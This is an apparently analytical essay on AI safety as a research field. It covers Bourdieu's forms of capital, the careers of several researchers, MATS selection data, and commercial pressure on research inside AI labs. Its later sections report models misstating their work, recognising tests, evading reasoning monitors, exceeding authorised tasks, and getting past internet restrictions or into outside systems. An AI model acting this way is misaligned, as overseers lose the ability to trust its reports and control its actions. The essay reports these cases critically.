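Both studies count collaborations, so neither can show whether AI safety is a field. Rivals who would never write a paper together may still belong to the same field, because each has to answer the other's criticism. Better evidence would be whose criticism researchers in different places feel obliged to answer.

At present, AI safety most plausibly contains some pieces of a field with a lot of open space between them. Interpretability researchers at a company and a university can check one another's results and probably agree roughly on what makes a result good. But no group of peers can rank an interpretability result against a proposal for a licensing law. A donor with one grant to give may have to choose between them, and then the donor's ranking is the only one available.

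This position has advantages. If a company refuses a project, the researcher can offer it to a donor, and if the donor finds it dull, a government institute may want it. She can play her patrons off against one another as long as they want different things and at least one of them wants her work. bradleclerc describes someone who uses interpretability to study racial bias and is too concerned with justice for the safety donors and too technical for the ethics donors. He suggests such people hardly exist. The number of mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's sample makes this doubtful, but having to satisfy two sets of reviewers would discourage many people.

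The disadvantage appears when a patron is wrong. Suppose the lab's managers respond to the researcher's finding by claiming that her experiment was bad. In a mature field, her competitors would judge the experiment, and managers who ignored them would lose credibility with the scientists they hoped to hire. In a space between fields, there may be nobody whose judgment everyone accepts. The company can cite its own evaluators, a donor can commission another assessment, and a minister can choose whichever conclusion she prefers. The researcher can switch patrons, but she can't appeal to peers with the authority to overrule them.

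Terrorism research has had this problem. Lisa Stampnitzky, in *Disciplining an Unruly Field* (2011), described it as a space between fields whose own experts keep lamenting its failure. Oxford Research Group's interview *Lisa Stampnitzky* quotes her observation that the state has been both the primary sponsor and the primary consumer of this research. Researchers who satisfy the state therefore have little reason to worry about their colleagues' opinion.

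A space between fields can become a field itself, though the Social Science Research Council's *How Interdisciplinarity Works* describes this as rare. Sociology, for example, emerged from the spaces between older disciplines, and universities eventually gave sociologists their own departments, where they could train and appoint one another.

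## Peer recognition and institutional power in AI safety careers

Sociologists benefited from having their own departments because people who train and appoint newcomers can shape a discipline for decades. Bourdieu studied this power in *Homo Academicus* (1984), his book on French professors around the time of the student revolt of May 1968. He found that some professors had real scientific influence, while others mainly ran the university or wrote for newspapers. He therefore compared what professors controlled and how often other scholars cited them, rather than relying on their titles.

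### How professors gained each kind of capital and passed it on

Moreno Pestaña, in *Homo academicus and the analysis of intellectual fields*, explains that professors in the book gained institutional power by holding positions that determined whether other people got posts. They sat on examining boards, supervised theses, and accepted colleagues' invitations so that those colleagues would accept theirs. This left less time for research, and the most powerful professors often had a poor reputation as scientists.

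A patron's power over younger colleagues depended on their hope of getting a post. If they had almost no chance, they wouldn't wait for one. If the criteria were clear, they could tell whether they deserved the post and had less reason to please him. The patron benefited most from having many contenders with a moderate chance and only a vague idea of how he would choose. He also had to judge when to let his students become independent. Good students would avoid a patron who held them back too long, but a student who became independent early might become a rival.

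Peer recognition is much harder to pass on than institutional power. A professor can train a student, write papers with her and recommend her to colleagues, but he cannot transfer his reputation to her. His successor will take over his chair even without having made any discoveries.

Peer recognition is also less secure than institutional power. In *Les usages sociaux de la science*, a lecture to French agricultural researchers, Bourdieu (1997) argued that it is the kind of scientific capital most open to challenge, because scientific innovation requires breaking with accepted assumptions. A director whose ideas are out of date, by contrast, still controls the budget until removed from the post. Bourdieu added that the most innovative researchers sometimes face violent opposition from their own institution.

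Bourdieu stressed in *Forms of capital* that converting one kind of standing or resource into another usually requires giving something up and works only under certain conditions. He thought scientists convert institutional power into scientific standing more quickly and easily than the reverse. The head of an institute can put his name on its papers and expect a polite hearing at conferences. A scientist known for her discoveries who wants to control a budget may have to spend years on committees, and she will probably discover less in the meantime. Few people have much of both kinds of capital, partly because each takes so much time to acquire.

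Moreno Pestaña doubts that Bourdieu measured scientific prestige well. One of Bourdieu's indicators was having more than five mentions in the *Citation Index*, which may show who is well known rather than who does productive work. The two are at least as easy to confuse in AI safety. Adam Gleave, the founder of the non-profit FAR.AI, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter beforehand. He adds that a researcher's influence may depend on how many likes she gets on Twitter.

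### The two kinds of capital in AI safety

AI safety researchers gain peer recognition when competitors cite their papers, adopt their methods or accept their work at a selective conference. An evaluator is highly recognized if rival companies choose to run her test on their own models. People have institutional power if they lead a lab team, allocate computing power, decide who may examine an unreleased model, award grants or select fellows. A senior government post also brings institutional power, whatever other researchers think of its holder.

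Some roles combine peer recognition and institutional power. A government usually asks a researcher for advice because of her knowledge, but advising it also gives her some influence over decisions.

Mentoring also combines peer recognition with institutional power. For winter 2024–25, the fellowship programme MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who asked for 223 fellows in total, but it expected to accept only 80 fellows. It wanted to choose mentors based on expert opinions about the quality of research directions, so researchers become mentors partly through peer recognition. Mentors then decide which newcomers get a chance and whose references to write, and their fellows' experiments may bring them further publications.

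Frontier labs run fellowships too. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its programme since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from it. Fellows can gain peer recognition this way, but they work on questions the company considers a priority.

The professors Bourdieu described gave up research time to gain institutional power. A team leader at a frontier lab also spends time in meetings, but her staff can use the lab's chips to produce publishable results in the meantime. If she is named as an author on the resulting papers, her institutional power increases her peer recognition instead of reducing it.

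A team leader's power at an AI lab is less secure than a professor's. Schirone (2023), in *Field, capital, and habitus*, reports the sociologist Michael Burawoy's objection that Bourdieu overestimated how independent universities were from the market. Even if Burawoy is wrong about universities, a lab's team leader depends on the market, because the company can move her team's computing chips to a product at any time.

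### Three careers

Paul Christiano first gained peer recognition outside AI safety. As an undergraduate at MIT, he helped find a faster way to calculate how much can flow through a network, and a paper on the method won an award at a leading computer science conference in 2011. He later earned a doctorate at Berkeley and joined OpenAI, where he had colleagues and computing power for experiments.

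In 2017 Paul Christiano was first author on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better one. A model learned to predict their choices, and the system being trained was rewarded for behaviour the model predicted people would like. AI companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots. Christiano had converted a company's resources into peer recognition, since his competitors adopted his work.

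Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He gave up the company's resources and had to rely on his reputation to attract donors and staff. One of the centre's teams, which later became METR, tested GPT-4 before its release, but could do so only because OpenAI gave it access. In 2024 the US government put Christiano in charge of safety at its new AI safety institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer still described him as its head of safety in late 2025.

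Christiano's reputation had helped him gain a kind of institutional power that no company could give him. Meanwhile, Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, took over from him as head of the Alignment Research Center. Christiano kept the credit for the 2017 paper, which he could not pass on to a successor.

Jan Leike, a co-author of that paper, earned his doctorate at the Australian National University and was working at DeepMind at the time. He moved to OpenAI in 2021 to lead its alignment work. In 2023 OpenAI made him joint head of a new team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, which gave him a great deal of institutional power, at least in principle. He resigned the following year, complaining that his team had struggled to get computing power, and within weeks Anthropic hired him to lead research on similar problems.

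When Leike left OpenAI, he lost his position and his claim on the company's chips, but he kept his reputation, which probably helped him get a new team at Anthropic. Anthropic may instead have hired him mainly for his management experience. The two explanations are hard to separate because he gained that experience by leading research.

Marius Hobbhahn reached a leading position faster than he might have under a patron in Paris, who could have kept him waiting for ten years. He was a MATS fellow before he became chief executive of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests whether AI models deceive people. MATS quotes him saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. On this account, he used his training and connections to start an organisation, and as a MATS mentor he now helps choose who gets the same opportunity.

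These are three unusually successful people, so their careers show what kinds of conversion are possible but not how common they are.

### Pay

According to Transformer, the average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. The comparison overstates the reward for choosing a company over a university, because students are still in training and many of OpenAI's employees are not. But it shows how much money someone may give up by staying at a university to finish a doctorate.

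Fellowships narrow the gap only a little. In autumn 2026, MATS offered fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month, housing and meals, and a larger compute budget of $8,000 a month. A student without such a compute budget would find it difficult to do the same research.

### Who gets into MATS

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 804 of the 2,203 applicants to the summer 2026 programme reached the stage at which mentors reviewed them. The mentors ranked 189, and 126 received offers, which is 5.7% of all applicants. People who applied for empirical research did best, with 107 offers for 1,683 applicants. Only 17 of the 445 who applied for policy and strategy received one. Some people applied for several tracks, so the track figures overlap.

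MATS rejected most unsuccessful applicants before any mentor considered them. It had a language model grade applicants' materials against a rubric, and rejected 1,187 people based on the scores. For empirical research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplied the research-skills score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the topics she had applied for, so such an applicant could score at most 80% of the maximum total.

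This rule makes sense for a mentor who has twelve weeks and no time to teach the basics. But it makes it harder for newcomers from other disciplines to enter, and Bourdieu relied on those newcomers to notice the assumptions that everyone in a field shares.

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) describes another criterion. Applicants put various AI risks in order, and MATS scored how closely their answers matched a reference ordering. A high score may show that an applicant has read widely, but it may also show that she already agrees with the people who wrote the reference ordering, which is not the same as being competent.

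### Whether it helps to know the right people

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) studied applicants who could each name up to two referees. Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the others. The gap was much smaller for referees from the AI industry, with mentors ranking 10.2% of applicants who had one and 8.3% of those who did not.

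Weak applicants dropping out before they named any referees could explain only a little of this gap, because a similar gap remained among the empirical applicants whom mentors reviewed. In the whole pool, 26% of ranked applicants and 10% of unranked ones had a referee from an AI safety organisation, a difference of 16 percentage points. For the applicants whom mentors reviewed, MATS reports an AUC of 0.568, which for a yes-or-no attribute like this one equals a difference of about 14 percentage points (2 × AUC − 1).

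The advantage could still reflect skill, since people who worked at an AI safety organisation probably learned something there. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that they trusted having worked with someone, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. One complaint was that every professor calls his students brilliant. The organisations had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so a bad hire was a serious problem.

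Their reasoning is sound, but it puts outsiders at a disadvantage. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for his research team, told Transformer it was much easier to take someone he already knew. A capable stranger can publish a good paper and still lack the reference employers value most.

The evidence that referee type predicts how fellows later perform is weak. In an earlier cohort of MATS, mentors rated fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation 7.65 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for other fellows. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) found that referee type did not improve predictions based on reviewers' scores, at least among the 59 fellows with complete data. The reviewers may have already noticed the qualities that led these referees to recommend the applicants.

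Even skill tests are hard to interpret. MATS (2026) found that a standard coding test predicted admission in three cohorts but not mentors' ratings of the fellows, and proposed giving the test less weight. Selection may explain this result, which MATS called a paradox. Applicants with poor coding scores presumably got in because they were impressive in other ways, so comparing only admitted fellows would hide much of the benefit of coding well. The same problem affects the comparison of referees.

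Other information in the applications was not much more useful. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) reports that application features together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. Because talent is so hard to identify from applications, employers have a legitimate reason to rely on people they know.

### Where the fellows go

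According to MATS, about 80% of its former fellows work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded a company or non-profit in the area. MATS counted more than 200 at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. The programme therefore supplies staff to the companies that build frontier models and to organisations that test them. A few fellows moved further from safety research. In a 2024 MATS survey, two said their work at Anthropic included pretraining, the main stage of building a model.

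MATS (2026) also asked former fellows in 2025 how the programme had helped them. They most often mentioned better research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). In its summary, MATS emphasises connections and validation over skill, which is fair if the last three answers are combined (75 mentions) but wrong about the most common answer. The respondents were volunteers, probably the more successful fellows, and people sometimes misjudge why they were hired.

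### Does a lab post bring peer recognition by itself?

Some AI safety researchers may think better of a scientist as soon as a frontier lab hires her, before she has done any work there. Transformer reports that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models, and that work without access to these models seems less relevant to some. Yet some lab employees say they have little more access than academics. A lab job may therefore bring prestige even when it doesn't come with the extra access that is supposed to justify it.

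A connection with a famous lab does not impress everyone. Anthropic is closely associated with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle language, have complained that the many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore academic venues and rediscover existing methods.

The opposing view is that labs hire researchers for demonstrated skill, so these researchers would be respected wherever they worked. Christiano fits this view, since he had published award-winning work before he joined OpenAI. MATS provides some further evidence. It offered applicants a test of research taste, the ability to tell which research directions are promising. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) found that, given one ranked and one unranked applicant, the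 test result would identify the ranked one about 63% of the time. This is better than the 50% expected by chance, but other factors could still have a large influence.

Both views may be right about different stages of a career. A talented researcher gets a lab post because of her early work, then uses the lab's computing power to produce better results, which earn her more respect from colleagues. Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for one part of this process, in which well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The researcher has earned part of her recognition but would have less of it without the post.

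Hiding authors' names and employers from some reviewers helps separate the effect of reputation from the quality of the work. In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017), Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin had two groups of reviewers assess the same papers for a computer science conference. Reviewers who could see the authors' names and employers were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. The conference was not about AI safety, but someone could repeat the experiment with safety papers. If a lab's name had no effect in that experiment, the claim that a lab post by itself brings peer recognition would be much weaker.

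Following lesser-known researchers after they leave frontier labs would also help show whether their standing depended on their jobs there. If it did, colleagues should pay less attention to their later papers, even when the papers are just as good. Christiano kept his standing after he left OpenAI, but he was already famous.

MATS could make a similar comparison with its own applicants. In summer 2026 it put 63 people on a waiting list after mentors had ranked them, and those near the top were probably almost as good as the last people to receive offers. Reviewers could judge both groups' later papers without seeing the authors' names. If they rated the two sets of papers equally but other researchers cited the fellows' papers more, the fellows would owe some of their recognition to the programme's name or connections.

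## Commercial pressure on safety research inside AI companies

A job at a frontier lab may raise a safety researcher's standing, but it also gives the company a say in her work. The company decides which researchers to hire, influences what they study, allocates computing power, reviews their papers, sets launch dates and can close their team. Outsiders see little of this. They can check documents such as contracts, announcements and dated reports, but otherwise rely mostly on testimony, often from people who left unhappy or asked to stay anonymous. That testimony may well be accurate, but employees who found the company reasonable had less reason to talk to journalists.

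### Hiring

A company could avoid embarrassing research by hiring people who are unlikely to do any. To detect this, researchers would have to compare job offer rates for equally qualified applicants who had and had not publicly criticised AI companies. Only the companies have the necessary hiring records.

Companies use noncompete clauses to protect trade secrets, but the clauses also make it harder for a researcher to take a blocked project to a rival. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes clauses that kept some former DeepMind employees out of the industry for up to a year. Google defended them as standard. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere, so a researcher's project might be worthless by the end of a year away.

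Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and threatened in its exit papers to take away equity they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists published them. The evidence for this threat is unusually good because the company had put it in writing.

### Choice of topic

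Managers rarely need to forbid a topic if their staff know which projects management prefers. One way to look for this influence is to compare research inside and outside companies. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) did this for five companies and six American universities in *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They conclude that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, has waned.

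*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 preprint by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, counted 383 safety and reliability papers from companies and 795 from universities. Safety made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers after an adjustment for shared authorship, so companies were not neglecting safety in general. But only 4% of company papers matched keywords for high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers.

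That gap is modest, and the topics that make it up are more informative than its size. Companies wrote about false statements and coding errors at twice the universities' rate (24 of 1,527 adjusted papers compared with 28 of 3,578), but about medicine and misinformation less than half as often as universities did. Commercial interest could explain both differences, because customers abandon a chatbot that makes things up, while misinformation mostly harms people other than the customers.

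Commercial pressure explains another result less well. About 0.4% of papers in each group matched keywords for flattery, persuasion and addictive features, which companies might be expected to avoid studying. No paper in either group covered addiction or emotional relationships with chatbots. The universities had no product to protect, so the lack of research must have other causes too. One that Strauss and colleagues mention is that outsiders have little access to data on how people use the models.

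The comparison also cannot separate the employer's influence from the employees' own convictions. Strauss and colleagues attribute the shift to worries about existential risk as well as to commerce. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone would probably study alignment rather than bias in any job. Tracking whether individual researchers change topics when they join a company would be more revealing. Universities are also an imperfect comparison group, since companies fund some of their research.

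### The safety share of lab publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post from January, estimates the share of AI companies' published research that concerns safety. A language model classified 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index by title. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. The author suggests that Anthropic owes its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023.

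Readers pointed out that the count missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes many safety posts. This omission could account for some of the decline. DeepMind's share is also hard to compare with the others because it publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots.

A more serious objection is that companies keep most of their frontier research secret. Suppose a company publishes 10 safety papers and 40 papers on making models more capable, so safety makes up 20% of the total. The next year its staff do the same work, but managers worried about competitors release only 10 of the capability papers. The safety share rises to 50%, and outsiders cannot correct for this without knowing what the company withheld.

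### Computing power and access to models

OpenAI publicly promised computing power to Jan Leike's Superalignment team, but outsiders have to rely on people such as Leike to learn how much the team received. The company's allocation records could settle the question, especially those from the weeks before a launch, when product teams want the same chips.

A safety team may be refused chips simply because its company is short of them. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the established labs often complain of having too little data centre capacity for open-ended research of any kind. To show commercial pressure on safety research in particular, one would need to find that safety experiments lose their chips more often than equally speculative experiments on new capabilities. Access to unreleased models raises a similar problem, because researchers who want to test a model before its release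 need permission from the people trying to finish it.

### Review before publication

Companies have some good reasons to review papers, since a paper might explain how to break into a product or reveal a customer's data. A review process is therefore little proof of commercial pressure by itself. Better evidence would be successive drafts of the same paper with the reviewers' comments, or the approval rates of papers of similar quality that are flattering and unflattering to the company.

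Neither is public, so the case rests mainly on testimony. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, on condition of anonymity, that review there involved an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. The employee said these staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports many of the non-profits that compete with companies for safety researchers, which is a possible source of bias but doesn't make the account false.

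The same person said that review affects which projects people are willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that will not be cleared. If so, the number of rejected papers understates the influence of review, because a company whose staff knew exactly what it would approve might never reject anything. A former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same man, also told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

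Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, made a milder complaint under his own name. His team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that the limits on publishing had become too much for him. He still considered some limits reasonable and had helped write the company's policy, which makes him a more credible witness than someone who objects to all review.

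The main evidence of commercial pressure at DeepMind is a *Financial Times* report from April 2025. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back research in which Google's models performed worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All three articles summarise the same report, so they do not corroborate one another.

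It is strange for a company to hold back research on a competitor's weaknesses. Perhaps managers feared that OpenAI would publish research on their company's weaknesses in return. If large companies spare each other like this, Bourdieu's argument for autonomy is somewhat weaker, since it relies on competitors to expose each other's mistakes.

Publication counts offer some independent support. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. But DeepMind had also taken over development of Google's Gemini models, which could explain the drop, since people building a product write fewer papers.

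Similar testimony comes from OpenAI's economic research team, which studies topics such as AI's effect on jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, citing WIRED, reports that Tom Cunningham left the team in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member had also left. The company's defence was that it should build solutions to the problems AI causes as well as publish research about them. That aim is sensible, but it gives managers a reason to hold back a finding until they have a solution to offer.

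Based on the testimony, both companies probably judge some research partly by its effect on their business. The testimony does not show how many safety papers they have delayed, softened or stopped. Much of it is about economics and trade secrets, and a company might treat a paper on deceptive models differently.

### Timing of release

Safety tests can influence a launch only if the results arrive before it. Outsiders can partly check this by comparing a model's release date with the date of its model card or system card, which describes the model and the company's tests. Fortune (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release and would publish a report. OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research model weeks late. These dates show that the companies launched before finishing their reports, but not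 that they skipped any tests.

The time allowed for testing is hard to establish, but sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before launch. A short deadline favours questions that testers can answer quickly, even if it doesn't ruin the test. Testers could count harmful answers to a fixed list of prompts in nine days, but working out why a model behaves differently when it is being watched might take months.

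A company may also time a release to satisfy a government. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a source, that the administration had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. Outsiders who knew only the release dates might have credited the company's safety team with the delay.

### Survival of the team

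OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it. Leike had just resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products." That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence were still at OpenAI. He did not think those who left had coordinated their departures. In October the company disbanded Brundage's team and distributed its staff among other teams.

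OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 is weaker evidence of pressure on research, because the company had created the team to promote its mission of ensuring that AI benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Platformer's columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) mentions the closure of Superalignment as a precedent, but Superalignment was a technical research team.

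Companies often reorganise, and safety researchers may gain influence by moving closer to the people who build the models. Tracking what happens to their projects after a move can show whether they do. OpenAI's economic research group, for example, belonged to Brundage's team until the company moved it under its chief economist in 2024. Cunningham's complaint about advocacy came within a year. This suggests that the move did not protect the group's independence, although one resignation is not enough evidence that the move caused the problem.

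Resignations can be hard to interpret even when people explain them. Tech Brew (2026) covered two from February. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and wrote that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", which is too general to show what happened to any particular study. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it had introduced advertising in ChatGPT, so she was objecting to the company's business model, not to interference with a paper.

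### Unflattering results in system cards

Companies also publish findings that make them look bad. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting some of its results plainly, but thinks the company has no plan to fix the monitoring problem.

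The researcher in the earlier example wanted to publish a similar result, that a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test. At least one company has therefore published this kind of finding about its flagship product, on the day the product went on sale. This is evidence against the view that companies suppress all unwelcome safety research.

A company's staff still choose the tests that go into its system cards and decide how much detail to include, and outsiders usually cannot repeat the experiments. A sentence in a long technical document also does less commercial damage than a separate paper with the same finding in its title. It would be useful to know whether OpenAI would have let an employee publish that paper a month before the launch.

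### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name.

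According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the trade-off is that a more persistent model may also carry on when it should stop and ask. OpenAI had recently paused some training after an agent got around its internet restrictions, but that incident involved a different model.

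The decision hurt OpenAI commercially, though perhaps not very much. The company still sold other models from the same generation. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes one that OpenAI released in October at half the price of its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Customers therefore waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship model.

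### Autonomy, legal prudence or reputation

On the most favourable reading, OpenAI's safety researchers applied a standard their peers would consider sound, and managers accepted the result at some cost to the business. That would show that the researchers had some autonomy inside the company.

But lawyers could have recommended the same decision. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face, and another model later accessed an Australian health database. If the company had then sold a model it knew would exceed its authority, anyone harmed by it would have had a strong legal case.

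OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, had just supported calls to slow AI development. The company had publicised its caution before. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions that in August the company told Axios first that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra.

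The commercial incentive alone doesn't determine whether a company will pause its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work that month, while Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and either caution or confidence might reassure investors.

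There is also a simpler commercial explanation. A business that uses an AI agent unsupervised needs it to follow its instructions and report honestly what it has done. GPT-6.1 Astra was bad at both, so it may have been a poor product as well as an unsafe one. When the safety and sales teams want the same thing, their agreement is little evidence of which has more power.

Internal documents could help show which of these explanations is right. Autonomy is more likely if OpenAI wrote down the required scores before it tested the model and its safety staff had the authority to enforce them. If lawyers made the decision, there would probably be memos about liability, and the company would be less careful about dangers nobody could sue over. If reputation was the main motive, OpenAI would likely be more careful with models the public knows about than with those it uses only internally.

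OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported on its work. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, although that model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports. The omissions may have been much less serious than GPT-6.1 Astra's deception, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard as the delay became more expensive. Outsiders would need all three models' scores on the same tests and the threshold for release to tell which explanation is right.

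### The charge that safety work is publicity

Some critics believe that safety research at AI companies mainly serves to improve their image. Transformer calls this "safety-washing" and contrasts it with the tobacco industry's denial that smoking causes cancer, since AI executives warn that their technology could be catastrophic and then present themselves as the responsible people who should build it first. On this view, even an alarming research result can help the company by making its product seem powerful and the company seem honest.

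The charge explains why a company might pay for research that appears to harm it. But it is too easy to confirm, because critics can accuse a company of suppression if it hides a bad result and of advertising if it publishes one. The charge is testable only if it rules something out. For instance, a company interested only in publicity should prefer findings that make its models look dangerously capable to findings that make them look unreliable. OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra leaves out known obstacles makes the model look unreliable, so it counts somewhat against the charge.

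Research motivated by publicity can still be good, since its scientists may also be trying to convince their rivals. The motive does harm when it affects which results appear and how strongly the paper states them, as the former OpenAI staff described. That influence would be commercial heteronomy even if every published sentence were true.

Safety research also does little for a company's reputation if nobody trusts the people who do it. A company that wants good publicity from the research has to employ some researchers whom their peers respect, and it is embarrassing when one of them resigns in protest. Well-known researchers can use this to bargain over what they publish, but newcomers who are unknown outside the company have much less leverage.

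## Academic capitalism and post-academic science in AI research

Commercial pressure can also reach researchers who have never worked for a company. A university professor may need a company's money, chips or data, and her dean may think more highly of her for getting them. Bourdieu saw such dependence as a threat to autonomy. Other theorists have described the same development in different terms, and some welcome it. Recent studies of AI research let us check some of their claims.

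### Merton's norms

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) argued that four norms govern science. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Under what he called communism, findings belong to everyone and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Disinterestedness forbids scientists to bend their results for personal gain, and organised scepticism requires them to suspend judgment until they have examined the evidence.

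Secrecy violates Merton's norm of communism even if the scientist gains nothing by it. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Other scientists admired his talent and perhaps his modesty, but Merton thought the modesty seriously misplaced. By this standard, an AI company that withholds a safety result to protect its sales does something worse than Cavendish did.

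Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science to experts checking one another's results, which makes honesty prudent even for the ambitious, and not to scientists being nobler than other people. This brings him closer to Bourdieu than the usual contrast between them suggests. But Merton also thought that scientists come to believe in the norms and feel guilty when they break them. Albert and Kleinman (2011) explain in *Bringing Pierre Bourdieu to Science and Technology Studies* that, for Bourdieu, scientists use rational arguments because these are the legitimate weapons in an autonomous field.

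The difference between Merton's and Bourdieu's accounts matters when a field loses autonomy. Scientists with the conscience Merton described might resist an employer for some time. If Bourdieu was right, scientists will compete by other means, such as publicity, once those start to bring success.

Merton also expected the norms to weaken where scientists deal mainly with laypeople, who cannot easily tell sound claims from spurious ones. AI evaluators are in this position when they write for officials and executives.

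### Academic capitalism

Sheila Slaughter and Larry Leslie studied universities in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States for *Academic Capitalism* (1997). They used the term for the market and market-like behaviour of universities and their staff in seeking outside money. Patenting an invention or founding a company is market behaviour. Competing for a grant is market-like because professors compete with one another for money but sell nothing. A professor funded only by government grants therefore also practises academic capitalism.

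Slaughter and Leslie argued that universities turned to such money as their regular public funding became less adequate. Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, reports that federal funding for all American research and development fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022, and that the private sector now provides over 70% of the total. These figures probably overstate the financial pressure on universities, because companies spend much of their money on developing products and 1964 was the height of the space race.

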